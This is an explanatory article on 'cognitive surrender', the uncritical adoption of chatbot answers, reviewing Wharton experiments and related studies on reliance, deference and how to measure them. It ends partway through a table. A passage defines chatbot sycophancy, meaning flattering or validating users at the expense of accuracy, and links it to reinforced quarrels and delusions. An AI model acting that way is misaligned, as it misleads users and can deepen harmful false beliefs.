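# Cognitive surrender to AI systems: how people hand over their reasoning, and how reliance becomes dependence

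## What does it mean to hand reasoning over to an AI?

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI system's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, two Wharton School researchers, gave the term this meaning in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a paper they released in January 2026. Psychologists, education researchers and software engineers have since started using it. The subject is close to dependence on chatbots and to reported cases in which long chatbot conversations accompanied delusions, but it is unsettled how far the three belong together.

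Suppose a tenant's rent rose by 10 percent last year, from $1,000 to $1,100, and the landlord now offers a 10 percent cut. The tenant asks a chatbot whether the cut brings the rent back to $1,000, and it confidently answers yes. The new rent would actually be $990, because 10 percent of $1,100 is $110. A tenant who checks the reply does this sum and rejects the answer. A tenant who has already seen that the cut applies to the higher figure might ask only for 1,100 times 0.9, which delegates some arithmetic but leaves the tenant to work out the problem. A tenant who accepts the reply without checking believes the rent is $1,000 again. If the chatbot had been right, all three would have ended up with the same number, and the number alone wouldn't have shown how each of them reached it.

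### Offloading, automation bias and surrender

Delegating the multiplication is cognitive offloading, which means giving a tool part of a mental task while still directing and judging the result. The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the idea in 2016. The usual definition, quoted in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, covers any physical action, such as writing a shopping list, that changes a task's information-processing requirements "so as to reduce cognitive demand". People tend to offload more when the tool is quick and easy to use, though their goals and a dislike of mental work also affect how much they offload.

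Automation bias, an older worry, is the tendency to follow an automated aid's errors or to miss what the aid fails to flag. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe it as over-reliance that persists despite contradictory information. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* separates errors of omission, where a clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, from errors of commission, where wrong advice displaces a correct judgement. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts how US Patriot missile batteries fired on a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. The operators had complied with the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

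In cognitive surrender, as Shaw and Nave describe it, a person stops working out an answer and adopts one that an outside system has produced. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* traces the phrase to the theologian Peter Berger, who used it in the 1990s about religious faith. In 2017 the philosopher Roberto Casati drew a related distinction between an artefact that supports a mental function and one that takes the function over, and *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) applies it to chatbots.

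### Two systems of thought, and a third

Shaw and Nave build on a theory that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. It divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind, System 1, and a slow, effortful kind, System 2. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave illustrates the difference with arithmetic. Adding two and two takes no effort, but multiplying 1,347 by 12 does, and many people won't bother unless they are paid to or enjoy it. System 2 tends to engage when the stakes justify the effort or when a person suspects that the quick answer is wrong. In the rent question, the quick answer is "up ten, down ten, back to $1,000", and people find the mistake only if they pause to think about it.

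Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the two-system picture is a simplification, and psychologists have criticised it. Shaw and Nave's own objection is that the theory assumes all thinking happens inside the head. They therefore add System 3, or artificial cognition, which they define as external (it runs on computers), automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the person using it. Nave argues that it is special because it combines features of the other two systems. A chatbot's reply looks analytical, like the product of System 2, yet getting it takes about as little effort as a hunch. Nave also said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that the mere existence of such a system changes how people use their intuition.

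The theory then describes several routes from a question to an answer. The rent examples here illustrate these routes and were not used in the experiments.

| Route | Path | With the rent question |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | System 1 | The tenant answers "$1,000" at once |
| Deliberation | System 1, then doubt, then System 2 | The tenant notices that the percentages apply to different sums and gets $990 |
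| Offloading | System 1 or 2, then System 3 as a help, then System 1 or 2 again | The tenant sets up the sum, has the chatbot multiply, and judges the result |
| Surrender | A moment of System 1, then System 3, then perhaps System 1 | The tenant glances at the question, reads the reply and believes it |
| Autopilot | System 3 alone | The tenant pastes in the landlord's letter unread and forwards whatever comes back |
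| Hybrid | Loops among the systems | The tenant verifies the reply before adopting it, or adopts it and makes up a reason afterwards |

In this scheme, a person who offloads keeps working on the problem after getting the AI's output, while a person who surrenders does not. Surrender and autopilot differ only in whether the person takes a brief look. The hybrid row also includes a slower process, in which repeated exposure to AI answers changes a person's intuitions.

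These are all hypotheses. Shaw and Nave could not directly observe whether System 2 had disengaged, so they inferred the route from whether participants opened the chatbot, what they answered and how confident they felt.

### Why the distinction might matter

Offloading hands a task to an outside aid. Surrender, on Shaw and Nave's account, also hands over control of the judgement, so the person's accuracy comes to depend on the machine's. Someone who offloads a multiplication can still notice an absurd result. After surrender, the person no longer checks the reply, so a bad one leads to a bad decision. In the experiments, people who consulted a chatbot usually adopted its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave also expect other signs of surrender, such as shorter justifications and confidence that stays high when the answer is wrong.

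*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also uses this distinction to explain why calculators, spreadsheets and search engines did not cause the loss of retained knowledge that it reports for generative AI. With the older tools, it argues, students still had to structure the problem themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test the distinction.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether people must be unaware that they are surrendering their reasoning. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes someone who adopts the AI's decision "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". But *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about software teams, allows that surrender can be intentional. A programmer with a deadline may accept code without reading it, fully aware of what that means. The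 January paper claims only that users *may* not know when or why they have deferred, which is weaker than Nave's later remark. Lack of scrutiny is the defining feature of surrender, and lack of awareness is best treated as common but not required.

Surrender also doesn't have to be a mistake. Shaw and Nave call it "not inherently irrational", and say that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice in areas such as risk assessment and problems with very large amounts of data. Nave said on the Capitol Forum call that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". For example, a tenant who is bad at percentages does well to believe a reliable chatbot.

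Cognitive surrender describes how someone arrived at an answer, not whether the answer was right. Researchers use a separate term, appropriate reliance, for following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who accepts every answer without checking still meets that definition as long as the AI is always right.

### Is surrender a new thing?

Shaw and Nave distinguish cognitive surrender from automation bias, anticipating the suspicion that they have renamed it. They argue that automation bias concerns specific errors of omission and commission, whereas surrender is a broader disposition to depend on the AI, in which the person stops deliberating altogether.

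This argument is about half convincing. The concepts do differ. A tenant who accepts a correct reply without question has surrendered but made no error, so there is no automation bias. But following a wrong reply is a clear error of commission, and it is the experiments' main sign of surrender. A broad disposition should also show up across many tasks and occasions, but each participant answered only one set of seven short puzzles.

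*Not all cognitive offloading is equal* gives a reason to distinguish surrender from trust. Trust is an attitude towards the tool, whereas surrender concerns who directs the thinking. A user can trust an AI highly and still verify its output, or distrust it and defer anyway out of habit. The same paper, however, divides offloading into dependent and autonomous kinds, which would make surrender a type of offloading rather than something separate from it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* likewise uses "metacognitive offloading" for cases where a clinician stops judging whether the reasoning is adequate and whether the AI's output fits the case. These labels describe much the same behaviour, but the field has not agreed on where offloading ends.

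The most direct criticism of the theory appeared in June 2026. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept that the experiments are rigorous but deny that the phenomenon is new. They call it epistemic deference, the ordinary practice of taking someone else's word, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis without following the reasoning. They argue that if AI differs from a doctor only in scale, speed and availability, the difference is one of degree, and psychologists don't need a third system to explain deference to AI. They expect that a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce the same results.

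Shaw and Nave had already faced a version of this objection in interviews that spring. Shaw replied that a human expert knows one field and is often unavailable, while AI covers every field at any hour. He added that human advice carries audible signs of doubt, which prompt the listener to evaluate it, and that AI gives few such signs. Most of these are what the critics mean by differences of degree. The point about doubt is more interesting because it can be tested. An experiment could attribute the same wrong answers, in the same wording, to either a person or a chatbot, and separately vary how much hesitation they contain. Shaw and Nave's three experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison.

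The critics cite a 2025 study by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot in which interacting with AI amplified people's biases more than interacting with other people did. They take the size of the effect to suggest a mechanism other than deference. If they are right, we should be less sure that a human adviser would reproduce the surrender results, which is a difficulty for the critics' own argument. The tasks differed, though, so the difficulty doesn't defeat it.

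They also argue that "System 3" is a misnomer, because people surrender to something outside themselves, while a system of the mind is inside. And they object that the theory assumes a person decides to consult a chatbot, when AI increasingly acts earlier, for instance by summarising and ranking search results before the reader has formed a view. They prefer "System 0", a layer that prepares what Systems 1 and 2 then work on. Chiriatti introduced that idea, so this is a dispute between rival theories. They have a point about the name, although Shaw and Nave define System 3 as outside the brain and say only that its outputs become part of thought. But the name matters little, because every result in the January paper would stand if "the chatbot" replaced "System 3" throughout.

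### A gradient, for sorting

Reliance on AI varies in degree, and the evidence can be sorted into four levels. In occasional reliance, a tenant asks a chatbot about the rent once. In routine offloading, the tenant has it do the arithmetic every month but still checks the result. In surrender, the tenant has stopped checking. Dependence is reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that leaves them functioning worse without AI than they did before they relied on it. Researchers look for that loss of function with an unassisted test, which people take without AI after a period of working with it.

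Nobody has shown that people go through these steps in order. Shaw suggested on the Capitol Forum call that someone might delegate coding, see it go well, come to trust the AI, and slip into relying on it for a book or for questions about mental health. This is conjecture, and the experiments with Nave covered only a single set of exposures. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, puts offloading and surrender on one "spectrum", but that doesn't imply that people move along it. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* theorises gradual habituation, but acknowledges that it measured people's deference only once. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale*, which develops a questionnaire for Chinese college students, expressly avoids implying that the forms of offloading make up a single developmental sequence.

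People can also skip steps. Participants in the January experiments surrendered within one sitting, though many had presumably used chatbots before. People can also become dependent without surrendering. For example, an accountant who checks every figure in a spreadsheet may still be unable to work without it.

One term used to discuss the reported cases of delusion is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Nave gives the example of two people in a quarrel who each consult an AI, have their own side reinforced, and end up in a worse quarrel.

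A delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence. The tenant's mistake about the rent is not a delusion, because the tenant would drop it after seeing the next bill. AI-associated delusions are delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. The press calls them "AI psychosis". A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which confidence in a false and implausible belief keeps rising.

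Psychiatrists have long known of shared delusion, or *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on the delusion of another, usually a close relative or companion with whom they live in some isolation. This is only loosely comparable to a user and a chatbot. In surrender, the user accepts an answer that came from the AI, but when a chatbot is sycophantic, the belief may start with the user and the chatbot may then endorse it. Whether delusion belongs at the far end of the same gradient as surrender is therefore an open question.

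## How often do people accept an AI's wrong answers?

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who asked a chatbot about a puzzle and got a wrong answer adopted it about 75 percent of the time. The rate fell below 60 percent when they earned money for correct answers and found out after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rate varied more in Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), in which a chatbot argued for wrong answers to science and logic questions. On the last question of the session, the chatbot persuaded people between 21 and 96 percent of the time, depending on how sure they were beforehand and what they had learned about its track record.

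### Puzzles with a tempting mistake

Shaw and Nave used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that bring a wrong answer to mind before the right one. Romero (2026), in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem*, gives the best-known example. A bat and a ball together cost £1.10, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five pence, which makes the bat £1.05. The tempting answer is ten pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. Participants typed their answers to seven such puzzles, which Nave and a colleague had reworded because so many people already know the originals.

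Participants with AI access had a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o next to the puzzle, and could use it or ignore it. Shaw said on The Capitol Forum's call that they could have talked to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. But if they asked about the puzzle, a hidden prompt made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. For the bat and ball, the faulty version would have explained confidently why the ball costs ten pence. The same people received both good and bad advice, so a difference in ability between groups can't explain the difference in their scores.

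### Study 1

Shaw and Nave recruited 359 people for Study 1 through a university laboratory and gave 238 of them the chatbot. The other 121 solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones.

These averages include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chat. People consulted the AI on 54.4 percent of the puzzles where it was right and 52.8 percent of those where it was wrong. When they did, they accepted 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones, so they noticed some of its errors, but not many.

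The 79.8 percent overstates how often the chatbot caused a wrong answer, because some people who followed it would have made the same mistake without help. People working alone missed 54 percent of the puzzles, and the chatbot gave the wrong answer that each puzzle tempts people to give. If we assume that the chatbot made no difference when people didn't consult it, the 14-point fall in average accuracy came entirely from the puzzles on which they did, which implies a fall of roughly 27 points on those puzzles.

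Shaw and Nave express the gap in accuracy between good and bad advice as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the distance between two proportions. The formula is *h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂, and the Study 1 accuracy rates of 0.710 and 0.315 give 0.81, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8 for a large effect. They also report that, for all three studies together, correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the chatbot was right. This is a ratio of odds, from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between puzzles, so it doesn't mean that people were right 16 times as often. In Study 1, they were right a little over twice as often with good advice as with bad.

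Participants with the chatbot were also more confident at the end of the session, rating their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, against 65.3 percent for those without it. The press often cites this 11.7-point rise, which was not significantly smaller for people who had been given more of the faulty puzzles. In Study 3, participants rated each answer separately. They were again more confident with AI available (82.2 against 77.5 percent), and about equally so whether the chatbot was right or wrong.

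### Deadlines, pay and feedback

Study 2 had 485 participants, 228 of whom had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. Participants with the time limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often than those without it (49.9 against 53.9 percent) and followed its wrong answers about equally often.

Accurate AI advice raised people's scores under a deadline but didn't reduce the deadline's effect, so the paper's description of AI as a buffer against time pressure is true in a limited sense. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with a deadline and correct advice solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles, far more than people with neither a deadline nor AI. But in the pooled data, the deadline lowered scores by 13.5 points both without AI and with accurate AI. People with a deadline who rejected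 a wrong answer usually failed to find the right one.

Study 3 tested whether people would check the chatbot's answers more if they had a reason to. Of its 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. The payments and feedback raised the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected from 20.0 to 42.3 percent. The share of right answers they followed also rose slightly, from 87.6 to 92.2 percent, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just trusting the chatbot less.

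The table gives Shaw and Nave's results by condition, in percent. The figure for overall accuracy with AI in Study 1 is the midpoint of the two accuracies given above.

| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, overall | Wrong answers followed after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | about 51 | 79.8 |
| Study 2, no deadline | 46.9 | 51.9 | 74.6 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 38.9 | 72.3 |
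| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 49.6 | 80.0 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 63.3 | 57.7 |

In four of the five conditions, people did better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with no chatbot, because the puzzles are hard. In Study 1, people without a chatbot solved only 45.8 percent of them. Going by the Study 1 figures, people using a chatbot that is right on a share *q* of the puzzles would solve 31.5 + 39.5*q* percent, which reaches 45.8 percent when *q* is about 0.36. A chatbot that was right only 36 percent of the time would therefore have done no harm on average, provided that people treated it the same way, though they would still have done worse on the puzzles it got wrong.

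The advantage disappears in the last row because pay and feedback made people much better at solving puzzles by themselves. With pay and feedback, people solved 45.5 percent of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, 19 percentage points less than they did without it. Without pay or feedback, the gap was 12 points. Each score without the chatbot rests on one puzzle per person, so the difference between the two gaps may well be noise, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers. Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so Study 3 can't separate their effects.

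### Where the 80 percent comes from

Across the Wharton project's 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, which include a small online repeat of Study 1, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time. In Study 1 alone, 238 people had the chatbot, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 80 percent of the time. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* presents the 80 percent as the result of the whole study. Romero reports the overall split correctly, but also gives the 80 percent without limiting it to Study 1.

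The pooled figure is better, but it averages over people with deadlines, people with bonuses and people with neither, so a different mix would have produced a different number. It also leaves out people who didn't consult the chatbot. In Study 1, people consulted the chatbot and adopted its wrong answer on about 42 percent of all the puzzles where it was set to be wrong.

Shaw and Nave classify the 73.2 percent as surrender and the 19.7 percent as offloading. Whether adopting a wrong answer proves that a person stopped thinking is a separate measurement problem.

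### Who follows wrong answers?

After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires about their trust in AI and their need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Trust had the clearest link to following wrong answers. In Study 1, each standard deviation increase in trust multiplied the odds of following one by about 3.5, while the same increase in fluid intelligence cut those odds by roughly three quarters. People with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often, but those who did open it were not reliably better at rejecting errors.

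In Study 2, trust again predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but need for cognition and fluid intelligence no longer did. With the three studies combined, all three traits predicted this in the expected direction. Jones and colleagues' experiments support the role of need for cognition, since people who scored high on it were the best at resisting persuasion.

In Study 2, 170 participants used the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than the other participants did, but scored almost the same on fluid intelligence.

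Participants answered the questions about trust in AI after the puzzles, so relying on the chatbot may have raised the trust they reported. This could explain part of the link between trust and following the chatbot. Measuring trust before the puzzles would remove this doubt.

### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people's answers were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give none. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, released in July 2026 by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, reports five experiments in which 3,132 people could decline to answer any question. The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that online texts rarely mention, and the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash,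 almost always got them wrong.

In Study 1a, participants could ask the live model the questions. Because it failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, the later studies used its stored replies. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, but neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Study 4 showed the AI's reply whether or not participants asked for it. The table shows how often people declined to answer, in percent.

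| Study | No money at stake: without AI | No money at stake: with AI | Money at stake: without AI | Money at stake: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

Press accounts have quoted the fall from 44 to 3 percent next to a fall in accuracy from 27 to 9 percent. The paper reports both, but for different participants. The first fall is from Study 1b alone and is the largest of the five drops. The second is from pooled data on the participants in Studies 2 to 4 who had no money at stake, whose accuracy was 27.5 percent without AI and 9.2 percent with it. In Study 2, the average confidence rating rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

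People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted the model's mistakes in place of their own correct answers or guesses. Even some of the 9.2 percent may have come from copying, because green, brown and blue all counted as correct for the turtle, and one of the three stored replies was green.

Marcoccia and colleagues attribute the effect to "merely having access" to AI, which is a little misleading. In Study 2, participants with no money at stake asked for the AI's reply on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, so nearly all of them had read an answer before deciding. The experiments therefore mostly show the effect of reading an answer. These participants also lost nothing by guessing, so those who had seen an answer had no particular reason to leave the box empty.

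The groups with money at stake give better evidence, because an answer pays off on average only if it is more likely right than wrong. The AI was right far less than half the time. By the averages in Study 2, a person with AI lost about 38 cents over the six questions, and a person without it lost about 7 cents. The money led people to ask for advice less often and, when AI was available, to give more correct answers, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The sums were small, and larger ones might have more effect.

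A newer model would have changed the outcome. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, all three wrongly answered the question about the car Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they often got the others right. People who replaced "I don't know" with a usually correct answer would mostly benefit. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is reliable.

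### A chatbot with a good record

The chatbots people use every day are right far more than half the time. This could either raise or lower the number of wrong answers people accept, because users meet fewer errors but have less reason to look for them. Jones and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they varied the chatbot's track record. However, their experiments were designed differently from Shaw and Nave's. In the first, for example, the researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, and allowed it to make things up.

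The participants, all psychology students, first answered 30 questions with two options each and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with the adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Some students saw the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

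In Experiment 3, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the adviser argued for a wrong answer. Students who had seen the adviser prove right four times accepted its wrong answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who had seen it prove wrong four times. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Students accepted the wrong answer 38 percent of the time when the adviser had always been right and 48 percent when it had always been wrong.

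This suggests that people adjust to a chatbot's reliability if they can observe it, and that doing so leaves them vulnerable when a usually reliable chatbot is wrong. The result also helps with the puzzle Study 3 left open, because feedback without pay was enough to change how much people relied on the adviser. Students' trust started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

The adviser was much more persuasive when the student was very unsure of the answer, as on the final question of Experiments 1 and 2. Even after getting all four earlier questions wrong, it persuaded the student 61 percent of the time with feedback and 89 percent without. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because the student was nearly guessing between two options. The estimated chance rate in Experiment 1 was about 40 percent.

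Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues predicted that a human adviser would produce the same results as an AI. In Experiment 4, students went along with AI advisers 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. This counts against the prediction but isn't decisive, because the human advisers were other participants who argued in their own words. Students may have followed the chatbot more often because its arguments were better.

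### From puzzles to ordinary questions

The number of errors people adopt from a chatbot depends on how often they consult it, how often it is wrong and how often they follow its wrong answers. In Study 1 those rates were roughly 0.53, 0.5 and 0.8, so people adopted an error on about 21 percent of all puzzles. If a chatbot erred only once in 50 answers, people who consulted it at the same rate and never caught its errors would adopt one on about 1 percent of questions. Better models can therefore greatly reduce the total harm even if users stop checking. But the remaining errors would be hard to catch, and a single one could matter a lot in a medical or legal question.

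Other differences between the experiment and everyday chatbot use make it unclear whether the follow rate would be higher or lower in practice. The wrong answers were designed to be tempting, which probably made them easier to accept than arbitrary mistakes. But anyone could check them with a few seconds of arithmetic. Checking a chatbot's claim about a drug interaction or a tenancy law takes much longer, so people may do it less. Participants also had little to lose, and many users of a real chatbot already know something about where it tends to fail.

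Research suggests that people also check less when they use AI on tasks more ordinary than the puzzles. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments. In one on consumer products, people with an AI search tool tended to accept the first answer, even on hard tasks where accuracy was low. In another, on medical questions, people with AI access checked facts significantly less and performed worse. But in controlled comparisons of chatbots and web search, average accuracy has been about the same, so less checking did not always mean worse results overall.

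Shaw and Nave call for field experiments, such as in financial apps and on health platforms, and for studies that follow people through repeated use. Their participants had little time in a single session to learn how often the chatbot failed. Regular users get many more chances to learn this, but only on questions where they eventually find out the right answer.

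## How can a study tell surrender from sensible reliance?

Someone who adopts a chatbot's wrong answer may have stopped thinking, or may have sensibly relied on a chatbot that is usually right. Suppose a person solves 46 percent of a set of puzzles alone, a chatbot solves 98 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chatbot will be right and the person wrong more than 50 times as often as the reverse. Unless the person can spot the bad replies, the best policy is to accept every reply, including the wrong ones.

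Marcoccia and colleagues call the difficulty of telling surrender from sensible reliance a central obstacle to studying reliance on AI. They tried to avoid it by asking film questions that the model nearly always got wrong, so that nobody could gain by deferring to it. But participants who had found other chatbots reliable had some reason to trust this one. The design therefore shows that deferring left people worse off, but it doesn't show that deferring was unreasonable.

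Whether a person scrutinised an answer is also separate from whether it made sense to accept it. Shaw and Nave count a trial as surrender if the person followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. By this rule, a participant who spent two minutes checking the sum, made a mistake and agreed with the chatbot has surrendered, while one who ignored the reply and typed a correct answer remembered from school has offloaded. The rule also leaves out every trial on which the chatbot was right, although people may have accepted those answers with just as little thought.

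### Adding up Study 1

Shaw and Nave's published rates allow an estimate of how much harm the wrong answers did. The calculations below, which are not in their paper, assume that people who left the chat closed solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles, the same share as people who had no chatbot.

When the chatbot had the right answer, people consulted it on 54.4 percent of the puzzles and followed it 92.7 percent of the time. Anyone who rejected a right answer was necessarily wrong. Expected accuracy is therefore

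0.456 × 45.8 + 0.544 × 92.7 = 71.3 percent,

and the observed figure was 71.0. When the chatbot had the wrong answer, people consulted it on 52.8 percent of the puzzles and rejected its answer 20.2 percent of the time. If everyone who rejected it went on to solve the puzzle, expected accuracy is

0.472 × 45.8 + 0.528 × 20.2 = 32.3 percent.

This is a maximum, since some of them probably failed. The observed figure was 31.5.

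So the large gap between people's accuracy with good advice and with bad advice follows almost entirely from how often they asked and how often they accepted the reply. Shaw and Nave call that gap the behavioural signature of cognitive surrender, but it adds very little evidence about what people were thinking beyond what the follow rates already provide.

Every 100 wrong AI replies that people saw caused a net loss of about 27 correct answers. This estimate holds even if the people who asked the AI were weaker at puzzles than those who didn't, as long as an unopened chat window didn't affect anyone's answer.

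So people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong replies, but gave only about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without those replies. If a suspicious reply prompted some people to find a right answer they would otherwise have missed, the chatbot misled people in more than 27 cases.

Neither number measures surrender, because participants can give the same answer for different reasons. Three participants might all type "ten pence" for the price of the ball. One worked out ten pence alone, then opened the chat to confirm it. Another copied the chatbot's reply without doing any sum. The third worked out five pence but dropped it, perhaps after much thought, because the chatbot disagreed. Only the participant who copied the reply clearly surrendered, and copying may not have made their answer any worse, since they might have said ten pence anyway. Study 1 recorded only final answers,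 so it can't separate these cases.

### Asking for an answer first

The obvious remedy is to ask people for an answer before they see the advice. For numerical estimates, researchers can then calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer).

Suppose someone guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, hears 60,000 from a chatbot, and settles on 55,000. The weight they gave the advice is the 15,000 they moved divided by the 20,000 gap between their guess and the advice, or 0.75. A person who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice. It also doesn't measure whether the advice was good, and a person could score 1 because they checked the figure in a census.

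Most experiments use questions with a right answer instead, and for these the simplest measure is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which people change to the AI's answer. Max Schemmer and colleagues refined this in 2023 by separating the switches that help from those that hurt. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe the resulting pair of rates, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives them as formulas, which amount to this:

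- Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI was wrong.

Someone who relies on AI exactly when they should scores 100 percent on both rates. Someone who always defers to it scores 100 percent on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who never takes its advice gets the reverse.

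Schemmer's rates exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. Suppose a participant wrote "ten pence", saw the AI give the same wrong answer and kept it. An older method counts this as over-reliance, although the AI didn't change the answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer's rates. The other two followed Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who include cases of agreement and class this one as detrimental reliance. Their approach has some merit, because a chatbot that confirms a mistake may stop a person from discovering it.

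Schemmer's rates would change how we interpret Study 1. If its participants had written down their first answers and otherwise behaved the same, then of every 100 who saw a wrong reply, about 46 would have started out right and about 19 would have finished right. If nobody moved from a wrong answer to a right one, 27 of the 46 would have given up a correct answer, or 59 percent.

Experiments that did collect people's first answers have found much lower figures. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, in which people judged things such as skin lesions, suspected deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI wrongly contradicted them, people kept their correct answer 80 percent of the time. They also usually kept their own answer when the AI was right, adopting its answer in only 34 percent of those disagreements. In *AI, Take the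 Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI advisers. Even when both advisers agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up a correct one only a little over 10 percent of the time.

If anything, these participants look too stubborn, while Shaw and Nave's look too compliant. The tasks and the AI systems differed, and some of Berger's participants were specialists, such as dermatologists. But the method may also explain part of the contrast. A person who has to commit to an answer has already done some thinking, and may not want to back down. If surrender means never working out an answer, then requiring people to answer first prevents the surrender that the study is meant to measure.

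Some evidence counts against this worry. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw an algorithm's prediction straight away, and others made their own prediction first. Fogliato's team found no clear difference in accuracy, though Guo and colleagues' reanalysis suggests the two groups were less alike than they seemed. Rearrest is also hard to predict however long someone thinks, whereas a minute's thought can solve a bat-and-ball puzzle. A better test would repeat Shaw and Nave's experiment and ask a random half of the participants to give their own answer first.

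### Telling good advice from bad

Following the AI less often is not an improvement if people reject its right answers along with its wrong ones. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from their general willingness to accept answers. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice by assuming that each answer seems more or less plausible to a person, that right answers seem more plausible on average, and that the person accepts any answer whose plausibility is above some threshold.

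Let *H* be the share of right answers that people follow and *F* the share of wrong ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity, *d*′, is 0 for someone who follows good and bad advice equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The response bias, *c*, is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for those who tend to reject it. The table shows both values, calculated from the published follow rates.

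| Group | Right answers followed (%) | Wrong answers followed (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2, no deadline | 80.3 | 74.6 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
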